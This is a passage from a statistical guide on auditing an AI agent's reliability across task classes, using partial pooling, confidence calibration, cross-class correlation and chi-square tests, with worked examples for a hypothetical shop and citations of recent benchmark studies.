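The operator must also decide when it has audited enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The tool stops testing a model on a kind of task once the interval around its success rate is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts at each question, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. The scores differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points on average. Middling success rates took the longest to estimate because their results vary most.

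If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before checking whether to stop. It does this because evaluators are often looking for a dangerous ability, and a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has that ability. An operator concerned about rare failures could get the same protection by having the tool count failures instead of successes. The nine settings did not test this safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately.

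### Combining a class's record with what the operator already expects

Ten contract summaries give little information about the agent's failure rate on their own, but the shop has also audited 510 other tasks by the same agent. Partial pooling estimates each class's failure rate from its own record and, where that record is short, partly from the other classes. The estimate falls between the class's raw rate, which is based on its own record alone, and the global rating, which ignores the differences between classes.

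The simplest version is the beta-binomial model, which has three steps. First, the operator chooses a prior, which describes the failure rates it would expect in a class before seeing that class's results. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, a curve over all rates from 0% to 100% with two settings, *a* and *b*. The settings act like counts of imaginary past failures (*a*) and successes (*b*). The shop uses Beta(2, 23), as if it had already seen 2 failures in 25 tasks. This prior has a mean of 2/25 = 8% and puts 95% of the probability between about 1% and 21%.

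The second step uses the agent's record. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of k failures in n tasks is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The height of the prior curve at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹.

Finally, the operator multiplies the two together. The exponents add up, and the result is another beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k). In other words, the real failures join the imaginary failures, and the real successes join the imaginary successes. The mean of the new distribution is the estimate:

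estimated failure rate = (a + k) ÷ (a + b + n).

For the contract summaries, this is (2 + 1) ÷ (25 + 10) = 3/35, or 8.6%. The estimate is also a weighted average of the raw rate and the prior mean, with a weight of n/(n + 25) on the raw rate.

| Task class | Raw rate | Weight of own record | Estimate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | 3.0% | 89% | 3.6% | +0.6 |
| Data entry | 2.0% | 86% | 2.9% | +0.9 |
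| Code fixes | 10.0% | 83% | 9.7% | −0.3 |
| Refunds | 20.0% | 62% | 15.4% | −4.6 |
| Contract summaries | 10.0% | 29% | 8.6% | −1.4 |

Every estimate has moved towards the prior mean of 8%, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. An estimate moves further when the class has fewer cases and when its raw rate is further from 8%. Refunds moved most because they have only 40 cases and their raw rate was 12 points above the prior mean. Contract summaries have the fewest cases and rely most on the prior, but their estimate moved only 1.4 points because their raw rate was just 2 points from 8%. Email has so many cases that the prior's 25 imaginary ones hardly affect its estimate.

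The larger change for the contract summaries is in the uncertainty. The exact interval ran from 0.3% to 44.5%, while the model's 95% interval runs from 1.9% to 19.7%. The shop hasn't audited any more contracts, so the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption that contract summaries resemble the agent's other work. The weaker that resemblance is, the less reliable the narrower interval becomes.

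### Fitting the prior to the record

Instead of guessing Beta(2, 23), the shop could fit the prior to the classes' observed failure rates, a method called empirical Bayes. The prior should describe how much the true failure rates differ between classes, but the observed rates also differ by chance. Milletarì and Kundu note that two benchmark tasks with identical true success rates can have different observed rates after a few attempts. The shop therefore has to subtract the variation expected by chance from the variation in the observed rates.

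The shop's five raw rates average 9%, and their variance is 0.0052. For each class, chance contributes a variance of about p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.0001 for email but 0.009 for contract summaries. The average over the five classes is 0.0028. That leaves 0.0024 for real differences, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points. The strength of the prior, a + b, follows from the formula

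a + b = mean × (1 − mean) ÷ variance − 1 = 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 0.0024 − 1 ≈ 33.

This gives roughly Beta(3, 30). Choosing the prior that makes the record most probable instead gives a result very close to Beta(2, 23). If the classes had differed by no more than chance would explain, the remaining variance would have been zero, and the best estimate for every class would have been the common average. Large differences between classes would have produced a weak prior, leaving each estimate close to the class's raw rate.

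Five classes are too few to determine the prior precisely. The record is only about 1.4 times as probable under Beta(2, 23) as under Beta(3, 30) or the much weaker Beta(1, 11). Beta(3, 30) would give estimates of 15.1% for refunds and 9.3% for contract summaries, while Beta(1, 11) would give 17.3% and 9.1%. An operator should try several priors and be wary of any decision that depends on the choice among them.

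The mean of the prior is 8%, although the agent's global failure rate is 5.8%. The global rate counts every task equally, so email and data entry dominate it. The prior is supposed to describe a typical class, so it should reflect the small classes too. When Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, it got 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the answers would be about 78%, but their model estimated overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two. *DIAG* (2026) uses the same shrinkage formula to estimate how often questions on each mathematics topic will yield useful training data, but more simply shrinks towards the global rate. Doing the same for the shop would reduce the estimate for contract summaries from 8.6% to 7.0%.

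The statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved a result in 1961 that justifies shrinkage. When someone estimates three or more averages at once from data with normally distributed errors, pulling all the estimates towards a common point gives a smaller expected total squared error than leaving them unadjusted. This holds whatever the true averages are, even if they are unrelated. The estimate for any single class can still get worse, because the result applies only to the total error.

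With partial pooling, a failed refund can also affect the agent's other ratings. If the 41st refund fails, the refund estimate rises from 15.4% to 16.7%, and the average of the five raw rates rises by 0.4 percentage points. If the shop raises the mean of its prior by the same amount, the estimate for contract summaries rises by 0.3 points and the estimate for email by only 0.04. The failure therefore slightly raises the estimate for every other class, and most for those with the shortest records. This version of the model treats all classes as equally related, an assumption the next section drops.

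### How well pooling works for AI models

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested empirical Bayes on language models. They drew small samples from large sets of questions divided into topics, and used them to estimate how accurately four small models answered questions on each topic. Because they had the full sets, they could compare each estimate with a figure close to the true accuracy. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times and compared three methods. One used only the results for that topic, another predicted a topic's accuracy from patterns in the other topics, and empirical Bayes combined the two.

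On multiple-choice questions, empirical Bayes had on average 30% lower squared error than the topic's own results and 20% lower than the prediction. Its 95% intervals were also about 20% narrower, though part of that gain may come from slight overconfidence. In most cases the intervals contained the true value at least 90% of the time, but not always 95%.

Pooling helped mainly on topics with 15 questions or fewer. It helped little on BIG-bench, a collection of tests in which most topics had plenty of questions. In the version that required an exact answer, pooling raised the squared error to 0.0016, from 0.0010 when using each topic's own results alone.

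Fogliato and colleagues also found that the most useful information for the predictions was which model was answering and how confident it was. Descriptions of the topics added little, so the method was mostly estimating how good each model was in general. This is encouraging for an operator with only a handful of classes, who couldn't learn much about the relationships between them anyway. It also means that pooling helped because each model was about equally good at most topics. An agent that writes good emails but mishandles refunds is a harder case. The tests also involved question answering by small models that are now more than two years old.

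More recent work has extended the approach to agents. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of calculating uncertainty, including partial pooling with the HiBayES software. The paper estimates how much extra reasoning helped on an agent benchmark, using larger and smaller amounts of data. The estimates from partial pooling were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. This stability is useful when each task is expensive to run, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a strong prior will keep even a wrong estimate stable.

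### When pooling flatters a bad class

The main objection to partial pooling is that it pulls a class with a high observed failure rate towards the average whether the class is bad or just unlucky. For example, the agent failed on 10 of 30 partial refunds in the shop's fresh audit, a raw rate of 33%, but with the Beta(2, 23) prior the estimate is 12/55, or 22%. If the shop's policy is to take a class away from the agent when the class's failure rate exceeds 25%, pooling would leave the agent in charge of partial refunds because it did well with email.

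*Bayesian-Agent* (2026), which keeps a beta-distributed estimate of an agent's success at each of its skills, notes that the pooled estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the raw rate over a middle range of true rates, but that the raw rate can do better near the extremes if the prior doesn't fit. For a class with ten audited tasks and the shop's prior, the pooled estimate is better if the true failure rate is between 2% and 27%. If the true rate is 40%, the pooled estimate will average only 17%.

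Medical statisticians have the same worry about patients for whom a drug doesn't work. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports simulated drug trials in which one subgroup of patients gets no benefit. Applying the overall result to every subgroup exaggerated this subgroup's benefit by 0.39 on the paper's scale, and the 95% interval contained the true effect only 15% of the time. One form of partial pooling reduced the exaggeration to 0.09 and raised the interval's coverage to 93%. Using only the subgroup's own data gave no bias and 95% coverage.

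So pooling made the subgroup with no benefit look slightly better than it was, but it also identified that subgroup more often. The subgroup had the worst estimate in 63% of the pooled analyses, compared with 51% of those that used each subgroup's own data. Without pooling, another small subgroup often looked worst by chance. Whichever subgroup looked worst also looked worse than it really was, by 0.29 without pooling and 0.11 with it. An operator who restricts the class with the highest raw failure rate will therefore often restrict the wrong one.

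The objection still matters, because the two kinds of error aren't equally harmful. Wrongly restricting the agent's emails takes up some staff time, while wrongly trusting it with payments loses the shop money. The operator can deal with this in several ways.

A wider prior lets each class's estimate move further from the average. If the shop keeps the mean of 8% but reduces the prior's strength from 25 imaginary tasks to 10, the estimate for partial refunds rises from 22% to 27%, which is above the shop's limit. However, a wider prior also makes the estimates for small classes noisier.

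Another option is to pool only classes that are alike. Partial refunds are more like invoices and discounts than like email. If the agent typically fails on 20% of tasks that involve calculating a payment, a prior of Beta(2, 8) would give partial refunds an estimate of 12/40, or 30%. Some methods adjust the amount of borrowing automatically. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) tests one on simulated school results. Strong shrinkage towards the overall average worked well where the simulation had placed the true scores near that average. Where groups of students differed more, adaptive borrowing was more accurate for groups of more than ten. However, it was no more precise than using each group's own data. The paper also cautions that a simulation can favour a method built on similar assumptions.

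The operator can also decide whether to pool by testing which approach predicts better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, analysed five tasks with and without pooling. The researchers checked how well each analysis predicted results it hadn't used, and chose the pooled one. The shop could do the same by fitting both versions to one month's audits and seeing which better predicts the next month's.

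Where a mistake would be severe, the operator should judge the class on its own record, without pooling, and act on the upper end of the exact interval, which is 53% for partial refunds and 44.5% for contract summaries. This will sometimes keep a reliable agent from work it could do, but the operator can fix that by auditing more cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a tool for small evaluations, also uses intervals without priors, although it acknowledges that Bayesian methods are appealing for small samples.

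### Correcting the agent's stated confidence

A class rating gives every refund the same chance of failure. The agent's stated confidence in each result could help separate risky refunds from safe ones. But when an agent claims 90% confidence, it may be right 97% of the time with email and 80% with refunds. The operator can correct for this by comparing the agent's past confidence levels with its audited results, separately for each class.

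Suppose the agent stated its confidence for each of the 40 audited refunds. One way to correct those figures is isotonic regression, which finds the best fit to the results among curves where higher stated confidence never leads to a lower corrected figure.

| Stated confidence | Refunds | Correct | Raw success rate | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 5 | 63% | 63% |
| 80% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 84% |
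| 90% | 22 | 18 | 82% | 84% |

The agent did better when it claimed 80% than when it claimed 90%, which breaks the condition. The method therefore combines those two rows and gives both the same rate, 27 correct out of 32, or 84%. From then on, the shop reads a claim of 90% on a refund as 84%. The shop would make a separate table for email.

*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. TrustBench uses isotonic regression to learn a separate correction to stated confidence for each agent and each field of work. In tests on questions about medicine, finance and general facts, GPT-OSS 20B was consistently overconfident, while the smaller Llama 3 8B tended to be underconfident or erratic from one field to another. The errors differed by field as well as by model,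 so a single correction for all fields would have been wrong for some of them.

TrustBench then combines the corrected confidence (weighted 0.3) with other checks (weighted 0.7), such as whether the agent's citations are real and its data is recent. The full system reduced harmful actions to between 10% and 13% of their original number. Corrected confidence alone reduced them only marginally, so most of the reduction came from the other checks. Using one field's checks and corrections in another raised the rate of harm by 25% to 35%. That supports treating each class separately, though it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the confidence corrections.

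TrustBench also has a weakness in that it corrects confidence using another language model's scores for whether an answer is correct, informative and consistent, rather than verified outcomes. If that model scores medical answers too highly, the corrected confidence will be too high as well. The shop should use its audits instead, since they record whether the customer got the right amount.

Audits are scarce, however, and dividing 40 refunds by stated confidence makes the groups even smaller. If a group has 5 successes in 8 refunds, the exact interval for its success rate is 24% to 91%. A correction also can't add information missing from the agent's stated confidence. If that confidence separates successes from failures no better than chance, as with most of the models in the Princeton study, isotonic regression with enough audits will correct every confidence level to nearly the class's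 average success rate, and the shop will again be using the class rating for every refund.

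## How far a failure in one class should lower confidence in the others

A failed refund is better evidence about how the agent handles invoices than about how it fixes code. Partial pooling, however, lowers confidence a little in every other class, as if all the classes were equally related. The operator therefore needs a rule that lowers confidence more in classes closely related to the one where the agent failed.

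### The update rule

The rule works on log-odds. The odds of failure are the failure rate divided by the success rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A failure rate of 5% has odds of 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 and log-odds of −2.94. This scale suits failure rates because equal proportional changes are steps of roughly equal size. Going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70, and going from 5% to 10% adds 0.75. The scale also keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%.

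Call the class with the failure A and some other class B. The operator has an estimate of the log-odds in each, but the true values could be higher or lower. Let s_A and s_B be the standard deviations that describe this uncertainty, and let r be the cross-class correlation, or how strongly reliability in A predicts reliability in B. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped and the operator learned that A's true log-odds were higher than expected by some amount, the best estimate for B would rise by r × (s_B ÷ s_A) times that amount. One failure doesn't reveal A's true rate, but it does move the estimate for A, and the estimate for B moves by the same fraction of that step. If the operator is equally uncertain about both classes, the standard deviations cancel out:

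move in B = r × move in A.

Suppose the operator revises A's failure rate from 5% to 10%, which raises its log-odds by 0.75, and B's rate was 3%, which has log-odds of −3.48. With a correlation of 0.2, B's log-odds rise by 0.15 to −3.33, a failure rate of 3.5%. With a correlation of 0.9, they rise by 0.67 to −2.80, a failure rate of 5.7%.

With a correlation of 0, a failure changes the estimate only for the class where it occurred. With a correlation of 1, both classes move by the same step in log-odds, which would raise B's failure rate to 6.1%. This is a milder way of marking down the whole agent than adding five percentage points to every class, which would take B to 8%.

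### How a long record protects a class

A failure in A matters less when the operator already knows B well. Let s² be the variance of the log-odds in each class before any audits, and let v be the error variance of B's own audit results, which is about 1/failures + 1/successes. The covariance between the two classes starts at r × s². B's audits shrink it to r × s² × v/(s² + v), because they have already settled part of what A could have revealed about B. They also reduce A's variance, to s² × (1 − r² × s²/(s² + v)), because B's results are evidence about A as well. Dividing the new covariance by A's new variance gives the number that replaces r in the rule:

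multiplier = r × v ÷ (v + (1 − r²) × s²).

The shop's prior from the last section, Beta(2, 23), has a variance of about 0.69 in log-odds. The shop's 200 audited emails included 6 failures, so v is 1/6 + 1/194 = 0.17. The table gives the multiplier for these emails and for three other records.

| B's own record | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
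| 1 failure in 10 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 6 failures in 200 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 60 failures in 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

(The row for ten tasks is rough, because the formula for v works poorly with a single failure.)

The effect of a failure in A on B's estimate therefore depends on the correlation that remains after accounting for B's own results, and that correlation shrinks as those results accumulate. If the shop had audited 2,000 emails and A went from 5% to 10%, the estimate for email would rise only from 3% to 3.2%, even with an original correlation of 0.9. With a correlation of 0.5 and the shop's real records, the 41st failed refund raises the estimates for email and contract summaries by about as little as it did under partial pooling.

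The best argument for lowering confidence only in the class where the agent failed is that the operator already has enough direct evidence about the others. This argument can hold even if the classes are related. It doesn't apply to a class with few or no audits, where the agent's failures elsewhere may be most of the operator's evidence.

### When the agent has changed

A long record in one class limits how much a failure in another should lower confidence in the first, but only if the agent and its tools have not changed. The formula above assumes that each class has a fixed failure rate, which the operator gradually learns. If a supplier has updated the model, or a tool has started returning bad data, the earlier record is no longer reliable evidence of the current failure rate.

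In that case, B's current log-odds are its old level plus a change. Two thousand old emails can be used to estimate the old level precisely, but they contain no information about the change, and neither would a longer record. The multiplier is therefore a correlation again, this time between changes in A and changes in B rather than between their levels.

Suppose a larger shop has audited 2,000 refunds with 100 failures (5%) and 2,000 emails with 60 failures (3%), and 6 of the next 40 refunds fail. If the failure rates are fixed, all 2,040 refunds count equally, so the refund estimate rises to 5.2% and the email estimate stays at 3%. But if the refund failure rate were fixed at 5%, 6 or more failures in 40 refunds would occur only 1.4% of the time.

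Suppose the shop initially put the chance that something had recently raised the refund failure rate to 15% at 10%. Six failures in 40 are about 17 times as likely at a 15% failure rate as at 5%, so the chance that the agent has changed rises to 65%. If the agent has changed, and changes in the two classes have a correlation of 0.5, the best estimate of the email failure rate is 5.4%. Weighting this by 65% and the old 3% by 35% gives roughly 4.5%, about 50% higher than the estimate based on fixed rates. The result depends heavily on the shop's initial 10%, which should be much higher just after a model update.

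The correlation between an agent's reliability levels in two classes can be very different from the correlation between changes in those levels. A capable model will probably be good at both email and refunds, but a broken link to the payment system will harm only refunds. Skill at coding may be a poor guide to knowledge of contract law, yet a bug that cuts off long inputs could damage code fixes and contract summaries on the same day.

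A general model upgrade doesn't affect all work equally. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents on 382 simulated professional tasks in ten industries. Between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the overall completion rate rose from 65.2% to 71.5%, but it rose from 52% to 76% in healthcare and fell from 56% to 53% in commerce. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the overall rate barely changed, but education rose from 50% to 69% while industrial work fell from 71% to 64%. Some of these differences are surely due to chance, because the groups are small. Judging by the percentages, there were 21 healthcare tasks and 36 commerce tasks, so Opus 4.6 completed five more healthcare tasks and one fewer commerce task. A new version also combines many changes, most of them meant as improvements, so these results can't show how far a fault would spread from one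 kind of work to others.

### Tracing what the classes share

To estimate how changes go together, the operator can list the components that each class uses. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, describe a structure common to current harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It has a main loop, a part that assembles the instructions, a set of tools, a way to hand work to sub-agents and a part that compresses long histories. A fault in any of these can affect every class that uses it. The shop's own list might look like this:

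| Component | Email | Data entry | Code fixes | Refunds | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order database | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Memory of past customers | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Document search | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Handling of long inputs | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Payment system | – | – | – | Yes | – |
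| Refund instructions | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Knowledge of contract law | – | – | – | – | Yes |

If the shop knows which component failed, it can lower its confidence only in the kinds of task that use that component. A fault in the payment system affects only the rating for refunds. If the document search starts returning old versions of files, the shop has reason to doubt the agent's work on refunds, email and contract summaries, while data entry and code fixes keep their ratings.

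If the cause is still unknown, the table gives a first guess. This guess assumes that each of the seven components behind refunds is equally likely to be at fault, and that a fault raises the log-odds of failure by the same amount in every class that uses the component. Email uses five of the seven, so the expected rise in its log-odds is 5/7 of the rise for refunds. The fraction is 3/7 for data entry and contracts and 2/7 for code fixes. If the agent has changed and its refund failure rate has gone from 5% to 10%, the failure rate should rise from 3% to about 5% for email and from 10% to about 12% for code fixes.

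The multiplier also depends on where the failure appeared. Data entry uses only three components and email uses all five, so an unexplained decline in data entry should count in full against email, while one in email should count only 3/5 against data entry. When simple work fails, fewer components could be at fault, and other kinds of work share most of them.

Some weaknesses come from a single component. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares AI performance across nine benchmarks and finds it especially poor on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, suggests inaccurate clicking as one possible reason. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined in this test of computer use to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent with this problem could be much more reliable doing the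 same job through typed commands. But METR adds that inaccurate clicking might not explain poor results on WebArena, where agents can receive web pages as text.

Faults in shared tools are harder to trace when they produce no error message. Hu and colleagues introduced faults into the simulated tools that nine models were using. Visible errors such as timeouts reduced the average completion rate from 67.5% to 62.6%, but incomplete data returned without an error reduced it to 53.4%. If the shop's order database left out some records, the agent could send wrong emails, enter wrong stock figures and miscalculate refunds, and these would look like three separate problems.

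The table's weakest point is its first row. All five classes use the same base model, but a model can be good at one thing and bad at another. One that is bad at arithmetic will get refunds wrong but can still write good emails. How much the shared model should count depends on whether models that are better at one task tend to be better at others.

### Evidence that ability is largely general

Researchers have studied this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between many test scores. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on all of them, a single factor will explain most of the differences between models.

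Early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie language models' scores. Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three in the scores of 29 models, including one for comprehension and one for language modelling, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and attributed 66% of the variance to one general factor.

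More recent analyses also find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports one that accounts for 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models, but it also finds a correlation of only 0.04 between a test of code writing and a test of difficult general knowledge.

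Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relies on this pattern for its Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale and predicts scores from them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index combines 39 benchmarks and that its predictions match the actual scores very well. The largest component of the scores accounts for about half their variance. A second, much smaller component combines strength at agent tasks with weakness at vision and mathematics, and the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude.

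Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

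Whether the classes depend on one underlying ability matters to an operator, because an update that damages a shared ability will damage every class. If developers train each ability separately, an update could easily make the agent worse at refunds without affecting how it handles email. The benchmark scores don't show which of these to expect.

### Evidence that ability is uneven

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In its 2025 comparison, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, science questions and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Horizons in both areas were doubling at similar rates, so the ratio between them was roughly stable. METR calls the individual estimates noisy, and models have since improved greatly.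 Even so, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still describes AI capabilities as "jagged" and expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Newer tests of professional work find large gaps too. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, running in Codex, scored 82% on a benchmark of command-line tasks but less than 50% on even the easiest tier of their own test, which draws on experts' past projects in 55 fields. On *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, leading models correctly answered 78% to 80% of the questions for healthcare practitioners but 36% to 43% of those for office and administrative staff. Some of ORQA's occupational groups contain few occupations, so the exact gaps are unreliable.

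An operator can't predict these gaps from how long a task would take a person. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, Claude Fable 5 produced work as good as a professional's on 15.8% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success rates did not fall on projects that take people longer. Models still could not transcribe music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

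*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) reports less extreme success rates. Workers evaluated AI output on text-based tasks, and most tasks had a success rate between 44% and 67%.

Coding agents have left the largest public record of real work. The AIDev dataset covers pull requests from five agents up to August 2025. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers accept or reject. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) calculated acceptance rates by type of task. The table shows the rates for three of the agents.

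| Type of task | Codex | Devin | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 92% | 71% | 61% |
| New features | 81% | 54% | 38% |
| Bug fixes | 82% | 43% | 42% |
| Performance improvements | 68% | 35% | 27% |

Acceptance is only a rough measure of reliability. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which most rejections came from abandoned reviews, duplicates and failed builds or tests. Of these, only failed builds or tests clearly count against the agent. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) points out that reviewers may also be less strict about documentation. The setting matters too, since *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) found clear differences between types of task in Android projects but hardly any in iOS projects.

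Comparisons between agents can reverse depending on which pull requests researchers count. Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of Codex's software-test pull requests were accepted, against 50% of Devin's. Pinna and colleagues used the same dataset but kept only closed pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on. Among those, Devin led by 64.7% to 59.6%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The filter probably has a large effect because 98.2% of all Codex's pull requests received no comments.

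### Which correlation an operator needs

These two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. A correlation compares models with one another, so it can be high even if every model is much worse at some tasks than at others. In the table above, all three agents did best on documentation and worst on performance improvements. The gap between the two, in log-odds, is 1.7 for Codex, 1.5 for Devin and 1.4 for Copilot. Most of this unevenness comes from the work itself or from how reviewers treat it, and it is compatible with a general factor. Such gaps give the operator a reason to rate classes separately, but they don't show that a surprise in one class is irrelevant to another.

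Only gaps that differ between models can show how far a failure in one class should lower confidence in another, and some gaps do differ. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 84% of the education tasks and 75% of the commerce tasks, whereas Qwen 3.5 Plus completed 56% and 81%. Correlations calculated from their published scores for all 15 models are about 0.6 between agriculture and transport but less than 0.1 between business and commerce. Both figures are imprecise and probably too low because the groups of tasks are small. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) also found that models often miss different questions. Taking the best of three models' scores on each of its 615 questions gives 92.8%, 4.5 points higher than the best single model, though some of that gain comes from picking the luckiest of three results.

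The choice of models also affects the correlation. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI notes elsewhere, so a sample of very old and very new models will make almost any two abilities look closely related. Such a correlation is less useful to an operator who has already chosen an agent and isn't comparing it with much older models.

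A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an agent's log-odds of failure in a class are the sum of a general level and an independent deviation for that class. If the general level has a variance of g² and the deviations have a variance of c², the correlation between any two classes is

r = g² ÷ (g² + c²).

Suppose the class deviations have a standard deviation of 0.5. Across many generations of models, the general level might have a standard deviation of 1.5, which would put most models' failure rates between about 1% and 19% if the typical rate is 5%. The correlation is then 2.25/2.5 = 0.9. But the shop knows which model its agent uses and has seen published results for it. If those results narrow the likely general failure rate to between 4% and 6%, the standard deviation is about 0.25, and the correlation falls to 0.0625/0.3125 = 0.2. The abilities are related in the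 same way in both cases, but in the second the shop has learned most of what they have in common before it sees the failure.

The high correlation helps an operator choose between agents and make a first guess about an unfamiliar one. An operator judging a failure by an agent it already knows needs the lower correlation, reduced further to account for each class's own record. If the agent may have changed, neither correlation applies, and the operator needs to know how strongly changes in reliability in one class correlate with changes in the others. None of these benchmark studies measures that for faults in a working agent.

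The shop can start with the multipliers from its table of components and correct them from its own log. After each update to the model, instructions or tools, it can audit a few dozen tasks in every class and record which failure rates moved together. It will take several updates to distinguish a pattern from chance. Until then, the shop can work out its decision about email twice, once with a correlation of 0.2 and once with 0.9. If the decision is the same, the exact figure doesn't matter. Otherwise, auditing more emails will usually settle the question sooner than refining the correlation, because recent emails are direct evidence of how the agent handles email now.

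## Telling a local weakness from a systemic fault

The shop learns from recent audits how often the agent now fails in each class, but not whether the cause is local or systemic. It can use the failure counts to decide which kind of fault to look for first. To find the fault, it has to examine the failed tasks more closely and usually run a few tests.

### Whether the classes differ at all

If the agent failed equally often on every kind of task, the separate ratings in the shop's record would reflect nothing but luck. A chi-square test checks for this. It works out how many failures each class would have at the common rate, here 30/520 or 5.8%, and measures how far the real counts are from those numbers:

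χ² = sum over all classes of (failures − expected failures)² ÷ (expected failures × (1 − common rate)).

| Task class | Failures | Expected at 5.8% | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | 6 | 11.5 | 2.8 |
| Data entry | 3 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Code fixes | 12 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Refunds | 8 | 2.3 | 14.9 |
| Contract summaries | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All work | 30 | 30 | 25.9 |

The test has four degrees of freedom, because the total and any four of the counts determine the fifth. If every class had the same failure rate, χ² would average about 4, exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time, and reach 25.9 or more about 3 times in 100,000.

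That last figure is too small. The chi-square distribution is an approximation that works well when every class has several expected failures (a common rule of thumb is five), and the contract summaries have 0.6. Four failures in the ten summaries would add 21.5 to χ² on their own, yet if the 30 failures fell at random among the 520 tasks, four or more would land there about once in 670 times. A permutation test avoids the approximation by using a computer to assign the 30 failures to tasks at random many thousands of times and count how often χ² reaches 25.9. This happens roughly once in 2,000 times, which is more than ten times the chi-square figure but still far too rare for a common failure rate to be believable.

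Refunds account for more than half of the 25.9, but they aren't the only exception. Among email, data entry and code fixes alone, differences as large as those recorded would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time.

Health regulators face the same problem when they compare hospitals. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) describes a "common-mean" model, which assumes that all hospitals have the same true death rate after adjusting for their patients' risks. When hospitals vary by more than chance would explain (overdispersion), this model labels too many of them as abnormal. A shop that compared every class with 5.8% would likewise raise an alarm about refunds every month, because refunds are hard. It should compare each class with its own past rate.

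As the previous section explained, though, standing differences between classes say little about how far a new fault will spread.

### Which rates have changed

Suppose the shop audits the same number of tasks in each class next month and finds 42 failures instead of 30. The table shows two ways this could happen. The alarm level is the smallest failure count that would occur less than 2.5% of the time if nothing had changed.

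| Task class | Expected | Alarm level | Case 1 | Case 2 | Chance of case 2's count or more, with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 15% |
| Data entry | 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 18% |
| Code fixes | 12 | 20 | 12 | 16 | 16% |
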